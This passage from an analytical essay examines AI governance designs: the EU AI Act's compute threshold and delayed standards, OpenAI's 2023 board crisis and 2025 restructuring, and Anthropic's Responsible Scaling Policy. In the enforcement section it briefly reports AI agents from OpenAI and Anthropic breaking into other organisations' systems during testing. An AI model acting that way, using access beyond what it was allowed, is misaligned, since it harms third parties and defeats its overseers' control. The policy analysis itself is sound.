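where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. In July 2024 Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The middle version, with 70 billion parameters, used about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, and the largest, with 405 billion, used nearly 4 × 10^25, above it.

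The threshold is useful only if computing power is a good guide to a model's capabilities and those capabilities are a good guide to how dangerous it is. The relationship between computing power and capabilities changes every year as developers find better methods. DeepSeek released V3 a year after the negotiators chose the threshold. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters at a time, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold, yet V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests.

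Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that methods become about three times as efficient each year. Taking 4.5 and 3, the negotiators' successors could keep 10^25 up to date in two ways:

| End of year | To cover models as capable as those of 2023 | To cover only the largest models |
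|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

The two thresholds are now about 2,500 times apart. In 2023 nobody had to choose between them, because the most capable models were also the largest. The Act's preamble doesn't settle the choice, because it calls for adjusting the threshold both for better algorithms, which is a reason to lower it, and for more efficient hardware, which is more naturally a reason to raise it. The right choice depends on whether a model as capable as GPT-4 is dangerous in itself. If it isn't, lowering the threshold would burden many harmless models.

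The threshold also excludes the computing power a model uses when it answers. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have improved answers by letting a model work through a problem at length before it replies. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, on some tasks, using ten to a hundred times more computing power on each answer could make up for cutting the computing power used in training by about nine tenths. On those tasks, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, although only the second would cross the threshold.

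### Too many models, and the power to change the number

Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10^25 by June 2025, compared with the one or two the negotiators had in mind. In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. They also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. On their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company would have to know the size of its rivals' largest training runs, which they often keep secret.

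The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. This resembles the ozone treaty's adjustment clause. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its test results or number of users, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on how to count operations but left the threshold at 10^25.

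These powers make the threshold much less brittle than the American speed limits were, because officials can correct individual cases where the number is wrong. But they have to find those cases first, and a dangerous model below the threshold may not come to their attention until it has caused harm.

### Late standards

The high-risk duties are phrased in general terms, such as the requirement that a system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) explains that harmonised technical standards would fill in the details. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies more than a year before most high-risk duties began in August 2026.

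The standards bodies missed the deadline. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment had warned of this in a January 2023 essay, "The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist". His warning came early enough for negotiators to have allowed more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

The European Commission proposed amending the Act that November, citing missing standards and guidance and countries' delays in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. It warned that such delays could significantly raise the cost of compliance. The 2021 assessment had predicted that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision, but not that countries would be slow to name the authorities employing them.

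Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to start. The amendments postpone most of these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

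Companies have spent money preparing, but none has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so the cost forecast for 2025 can't be checked against actual compliance costs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and impose fines.

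The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data, although the duty to do so had applied for a year.

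The harder test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The Act's designers had foreseen this kind of harm, and the most advanced developers had to address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks. But those duties apply to models on the market, and the Act broadly exempts research and testing before release.

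Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That rule may be sensible, but a court could well decide that the Act doesn't contain it. The drafters used release as a proxy for the moment when a model can hurt people outside the company. The proxy works fairly well for a chatbot, but an agent that can get onto the internet by itself may do harm before the company releases it.

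Kolt and colleagues criticise another limit on the Act's reach, its definition of systemic risk. They think this definition, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harms, largely ignores the unpredictable ways that failures spread through connected systems. The gap is real, but it would be hard to fine a developer for failing to prepare for something nobody could foresee.

In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A duty to report incidents can't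 help much in those cases.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information on 24 November. It also describes an open letter in which researchers and campaigners ask the Commission to move on to evaluations and fines if necessary, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing power and test results. Without that capacity, officials depend on the companies even to learn which models cross the threshold.

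### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, or other governments may copy the rules. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that both would probably happen for parts of the AI Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers usually test a model once before selling it around the world, so safety work done for the EU should also protect people elsewhere. But several signatories had published safety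 policies before the code existed, and it isn't clear how much the code changed what they do. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama that handles images, although it was mainly worried about EU privacy law.

The evidence that the Act has influenced other governments is weaker. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" AI. Colorado adopted rules for high-risk systems the same year, then postponed them before they took effect. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Governments outside Europe that have adopted compute thresholds have tended to use the figure from Biden's short-lived order rather than the EU's. California, New York and South Korea all use 10^26.

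There are also signs that the United States influenced the EU. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* notes that political commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision to revise the Act. The missing standards were reason enough for a delay, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. The forecast of a Brussels effect was right about some companies' practices but has so far been mostly wrong about foreign legislation.

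### Does revision show that the design works?

Virkkunen maintains that "Europe anticipated this development" and calls the Act's framework durable (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, argue more carefully that changing rules after learning more is crucial to regulating a changing technology, and they call the idea that lawmakers get only one attempt a fallacy. The Act supports their argument in several respects. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can update the compute threshold, and developers can revise their methods under the code of practice without waiting for a new law. With the 2026 ban on sexual images, legislators also responded to a harm they had overlooked.

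The postponement is poor evidence for this view, however. Legislators had learned that the preparations were late, but not whether the high-risk duties were too strict or too lax, since nobody had tried them. They also had to pass a new law to move the dates, because the Act's provisions for revision didn't let the Commission do so. The Centre for Future Generations worries that the Act came too early and could lock institutions into the wrong path, an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. The rules for general-purpose models are a better example of successful revision, but negotiators added them before the Act became law, when changing the text was still relatively easy.

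### The four questions for the AI Act

1. The designers said that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025, and that technical standards would supply the details. They later set a threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models.
2. The share may prove right, but the cost is untested because the high-risk duties won't start until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, which weren't in the 2021 proposal, are already in force. Their threshold soon covered dozens of models, and enforcement against developers of those models has so far consisted of questions.
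3. The Future of Life Institute pointed out the missing models within months, and Pouget predicted the missing standards more than three years before the duties were due to begin. Voss and the Center for Data Innovation expected higher costs, and nobody can yet say whether they were right.
4. The drafters sorted systems by purpose just as developers were building models without one, and they set deadlines that depended on work by standards bodies and national governments. The compute threshold aged quickly because it stood for both size and capability, which soon came apart. The Commission could correct the threshold by itself, but it couldn't produce the standards or move the deadlines.

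## OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2015–2025

OpenAI's founders seemed to depend on far fewer people than the European Commission, which couldn't hurry the standards bodies and national governments that the AI Act's timetable depended on. The founders gave a small nonprofit board legal control of the company, including the power to dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but within five days he had his job back and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats.

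### The structure as designed

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted it to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 they had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, which would raise the money under the nonprofit's control. It had three main protections:

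- Duty. The company's first obligation was to OpenAI's charter, whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits everyone. Investors and employees signed agreements that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".
- Control. The nonprofit's board governed the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
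- Capped returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit owned everything above the caps.

"The mission comes first", the founders wrote. The company's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, telling a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

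The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year and nobody replaced them, so four votes made a majority. The four who voted to dismiss Altman were Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

### Five days in November 2023

By then Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and supplied its computing power. Semafor reported that much of this investment was in cloud computing and that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the cash. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year.

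- Friday 17 November. The board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it, and that Brockman would no longer be its chairman. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In the statement, published by OpenAI (2023), the directors said they expected "a seamless transition". Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes before the public, said that it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien (2023)). Brockman resigned, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures that day.
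- Saturday 18 November. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices.
- Sunday 19 November. Murati was by now trying to get Altman reinstated. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.
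- Monday 20 November. Employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 by the end of the day. Sutskever was one of them. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, as Fortune (2023) reported.
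- Tuesday 21 November. Shear had threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman got his own seat back in March 2024.

The share sale went ahead a few months later.

### Why the dismissal didn't hold

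The directors had the legal right to remove Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In findings OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted "within its broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The board could decide only who was chief executive. To run the company under somebody else, it also needed researchers to keep working, Microsoft to keep supplying computing power and investors to keep putting in money. None of these groups had much reason to stay if the others were leaving. Thrive's investors were unlikely to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company without staff, and staff had less reason to stay if nobody would buy their shares.

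OpenAI's employees faced a coordination problem in deciding whether to leave, and Microsoft's offer changed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if most colleagues stay and 2 if most leave, while an ordinary job elsewhere is worth 4. If the employee puts the probability that most colleagues will stay at *p*, staying is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, so it is better than leaving when *p* is above one quarter. If Microsoft then offers a job alongside the same colleagues, worth 7, staying is better only when *p* is above five eighths. An employee who thought the chances were even would have stayed on Saturday, before the offer, and left on Monday, after it, although the board's legal powers were the same on both days.

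Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also removed the board's last resort, which was to let the company collapse. An ordinary board has to care whether its company survives, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the company's chief strategy officer reportedly told Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal. Sutskever later testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. In principle, a director who believes that can ignore a threat by staff to quit. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have carried on with the same work, with no nonprofit above them. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and rights it needed to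 continue without OpenAI.

The employees may have been bluffing. That December, Business Insider reported that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressured to sign. The directors couldn't find out whether they were bluffing without risking the company. By Monday, one of the four directors had also signed the letter.

### What the founders could have foreseen in 2019

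In their 2019 announcement, the founders said they needed billions of dollars for "large-scale cloud compute" and wanted to attract employees with "startup-like equity". It wasn't hard to infer that a board that depended on investors' money and employees' skills would struggle to defy both groups at once.

The designers wrote protections to stop investors from using votes or lawsuits to put profit first. But even after accepting that the mission came first, investors could still refuse to invest again and employees could still resign. Unlike the original nonprofit, the capped-profit company also gave employees a financial reason to resist anything that threatened the value of their shares.

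Some people foresaw part of this. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that competition and the pressure to raise money were eroding OpenAI's founding ideals. She anticipated the direction well, but she did not predict that the board would dismiss a chief executive and have to take him back. No well-known warning from 2019 seems to describe how employees and a partner could together make the board's main power unusable.

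WilmerHale found that the directors who used the power also "did not anticipate that [their] actions would destabilize the Company". They had worried about Altman's influence beforehand. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had kept his 52-page memo on Altman's conduct from Altman because he "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". The directors took great care to stop Altman from blocking the vote but gave much less thought to what he could do after it.

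### Bad design or bad use?

Toner and McCauley blamed the design, writing in The Economist in May 2024 that, in their experience, "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Some former employees have been harsher, including one who called the charter and mission "a facade to manipulate [OpenAI's] workforce and the public" in a 2025 court filing (Fortune, 2025).

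Others think the structure could have worked with a better board. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, though he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Nadella called Altman's dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had failed to be candid about (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

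The board made its position worse by failing to choose an interim chief executive who supported the decision or to give employees any evidence for it. With more support on the first day, it might have survived the weekend, but it would still have needed the consent of Nadella and the senior staff. They were also the people most likely to tell Altman, so a board that consulted them properly might never have reached a vote. If directors can remove a chief executive only when the company's largest investor agrees, they have much less independence than the founders promised.

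A third view is that the structure did constrain OpenAI, through state officials the founders didn't mention in 2019. American states supervise charities. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. OpenAI therefore couldn't end its nonprofit's control simply by voting to do so. The evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's attempt to end that control.

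### The 2025 restructuring

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts. The plan was urgent because some of the money investors promised over the next few months depended on a change of structure. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December, a new for-profit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to the critics' group Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have the powers of a minority shareholder in the company.

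The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it and Microsoft about 27 percent. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Delaware obtained in return for not objecting:

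- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's directors had to be in the same position.

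The nonprofit's legal status probably did more to preserve its control than its board did in 2023. The final terms differ greatly from the December plan, and the two states had the power to take OpenAI to court. But the attorney general's office was describing its own success, and OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign.

The nonprofit's control is now narrower than in the 2019 design. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in everything, while the new terms do so only for safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes them for leaving out matters such as lobbying. The Foundation's board and the company's board can still share most of their members, so the Foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", since there was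 no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025), so it still relies heavily on the partner whose offer defeated the board.

A board may find it easier to halt a release than to dismiss its chief executive. Employees lose some money if their model comes out three months late, but they keep their jobs and their boss, so they have less reason to leave together.

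The caps on investors' returns are gone, as Obsolete predicted in May. In a much simplified model, suppose the company eventually pays out a total of *V* and the caps add up to *C*. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received nothing until the caps were reached and everything after that, or *V* − *C*. Its new stake gives it about 0.26*V*, leaving aside its rights to further shares. The old rules are better for the nonprofit when *V* is above *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*. If the caps came to $1 trillion, a payout of $1 trillion would now give the nonprofit $260 billion instead of nothing, but a payout of $10 trillion, the kind of outcome the founders designed the caps for, would give it $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

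The OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and gave away about $41 million that year.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, chose a different design. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an "experiment" in which five trustees with no financial stake elect a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The Trust dates from 2021, and the company's lawyers explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) three weeks before Altman's dismissal. Its original designers therefore knew OpenAI's structure but not how it would fail. Under the later terms of Anthropic's 2026 public share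 sale, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders receive 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and employees get a vote on a few. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This formalizes some of the power that OpenAI's staff turned out to have, and it makes a repeat of November 2023 less likely, partly by weakening the Trust.

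### The four questions for OpenAI's board

1. The founders said that the mission would come before investors' returns, and that a board with little financial interest in the company would make sure of it. Altman said it mattered that the board could fire him.
2. The board fired him and had to take him back within five days. Two years later the nonprofit kept legal control, with strong powers over safety, but gave up the caps and the general priority of the mission over profit.
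3. Hao warned in 2020 that the need for money was eroding OpenAI's ideals. The founders had described the dependence on investors and staff themselves, but apparently nobody worked out in public what it would mean for a dismissal, and the directors who carried one out expected a smooth transition.
4. The founders gave the board authority over the company but no hold on the people and computers it needed. Microsoft's offer let employees leave together, and the board had given them little reason to stay. The nonprofit kept its control in 2025 because two attorneys general could enforce the law on charities, whether or not OpenAI's employees and investors agreed.

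## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no outside enforcer, whereas two attorneys general could hold OpenAI to charity law. In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise. People who shaped the policy have since described what they hoped for and what went wrong, which designers seldom do. They wrote in hindsight and have a stake in how the policy is judged, so documents from 2023 and 2024 are a useful check on their accounts.

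### The 2023 policy

The policy rests on if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these as promises that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain precautions in place, or will delay its work until it does. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same promise, because it requires little beyond testing until a dangerous capability appears.

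In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

| Level | Which models | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that plainly can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much use. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here. | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
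| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or have a limited ability to act on their own | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat, and no release until experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this level before training an ASL-3 model | To be decided with the definition |

Anthropic would pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its safety measures, and it would manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. The board could revise the policy, but Anthropic expected most revisions to be incremental. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state pushing ahead with AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. According to a footnote, a catastrophic risk from other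 companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

The policy also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and the tests were supposed to give warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units, so the tests should give warning from 100. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next comes at 396, and the engineers can still stop before 600.

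This required researchers to predict what a model would do with six times as much compute, which they couldn't do. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed one of its sets of tests to establish the margin. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough for confident predictions, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

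### What the designers hoped for

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a research group that tests AI models, develop the general idea of responsible scaling policies. He was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments. He began advising the company on its policy about a year later, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. His account is therefore good evidence of the idea's purpose and of the later problems, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended in 2023.

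In an account published alongside the new policy, Karnofsky lists three goals: to make companies work urgently on precautions, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Anthropic (2026) describes similar hopes and adds that the company had known some later precautions might be impossible for one company alone, and had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

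Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. His 2024 paper partly supports this, since the main benefits it lists are preparing for regulation and planning precautions, but it also includes delay in its definition of an if-then commitment. Anthropic gave the pause more prominence. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for scaling policies, the company called the pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

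### Pressure inside the company

The designers expected a company to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a safety standard it had set in public. This pressure worked best against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and some had to put up with customers who were unhappy that the classifiers blocked their harmless requests. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. Some rivals have since built similar classifiers, which could mean that the policy spread or that Anthropic would have built its own without it.

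Anthropic forecast the timing of the ASL-3 precautions well. It predicted that they might become relevant "in the next year or two" and activated them 20 months later, in May 2025.

Security went less well. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 was meant to stop even sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Anthropic settled the question the same month by excluding such employees from the threats the standard covers. It reasoned that misuse at this level was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion, and thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

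Karnofsky thinks the policy's provisions for levels above ASL-3 did harm. Anthropic's staff understood that they would have to protect their models from state-backed hackers, and the research institute RAND describes its highest standard of such protection as "currently not possible". The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the capabilities requiring this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to be ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years.

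So the staff had no achievable target, and had a strong reason to find that each new model fell below the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of the company's thresholds, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. But it said that ruling out this ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

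Karnofsky concludes that public targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. The 2023 targets were based on what would make the risk low, whether or not a company could meet them.

### Rivals and legislators

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic hoped the policy would inspire policymakers and other companies, and it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, Centre for the Governance of AI) counts eleven companies that followed Anthropic and describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Not all the credit belongs to Anthropic, because METR and the British government were promoting the same idea.

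The policies modeled on Anthropic's were often looser than the original. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's framework left the company to decide case by case which precautions a capability required. Legislators mostly adopted the requirement to have and publish a framework. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious precautions or a pause.

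He had hoped that if companies agreed on what safety would require, governments would be more likely to demand it. He now thinks legislators are much more willing to mandate measures that companies already take without slowing down. His revised plan is to get companies to adopt more measures of this kind, so that laws can then mandate them.

### Agreement about the risks

Anthropic expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with the models' help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models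 are available by the time they end.

The design of the tests made this likely. Karnofsky explained in 2024 that most tests set tasks easier than making a weapon, so a model that did badly was probably harmless. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass an easy test 95 percent of the time and a harmless one 50 percent. Failing the test would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.5 percent, but passing would raise it only to about 9 percent. A 9 percent chance may be enough for a cautious company to add safeguards, but it won't persuade a sceptical government to restrict an industry.

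Karnofsky had imagined a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough that outsiders would be convinced of the danger. He now expects a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous.

Governments did not step in with regulation. Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds were ambiguous, some precautions were more than any company could manage alone, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky says the lack of regulation was not new by 2026, and that for him the main reason was to correct design flaws.

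### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 precautions in the first group and moves protection against state-backed theft to the second. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. New Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and the public version omits important information.

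As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The new version promises a delay in two situations. Both involve a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
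- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then hold back until it is at least as safe as they are.

Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably the most likely case. The second condition is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time. In a close race, the company promises to explain its decision, and its board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if the argument relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

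The exception for competitors grew in stages. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, already let Anthropic lower its precautions if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. That version still started from strict rules, whereas the 2026 version starts from looser ones, which Anthropic will tighten if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Thresholds have remained hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and two of the four revisions since February had changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under the latest wording, a model has not crossed this threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. The company admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Not every revision loosened the policy, since one in April let the Trust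 request outside reviews.

### What critics predicted in 2023

Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards, published a long criticism of such policies in October 2023. Three of his arguments can now be checked.

METR had suggested that a company could keep going if it had tried everything else, its rivals were more dangerous, and it said openly that this was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and argued that it would destroy the commitments, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He acknowledged that Anthropic had included only a weak form of it. He made this argument before any company had used the clause. Anthropic then widened the exception and later made the same reasoning the basis of its new policy.

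He also argued that the thresholds described capabilities without saying how much risk was acceptable, so nobody could verify that a model below them was safe. The zone of ambiguity supports his argument. His remedy was to state the acceptable probability of a catastrophe, but that might not have helped much. A company that can't tell whether its model helps beginners make weapons will struggle to say whether the chance of a catastrophe is above or below 0.1 percent.

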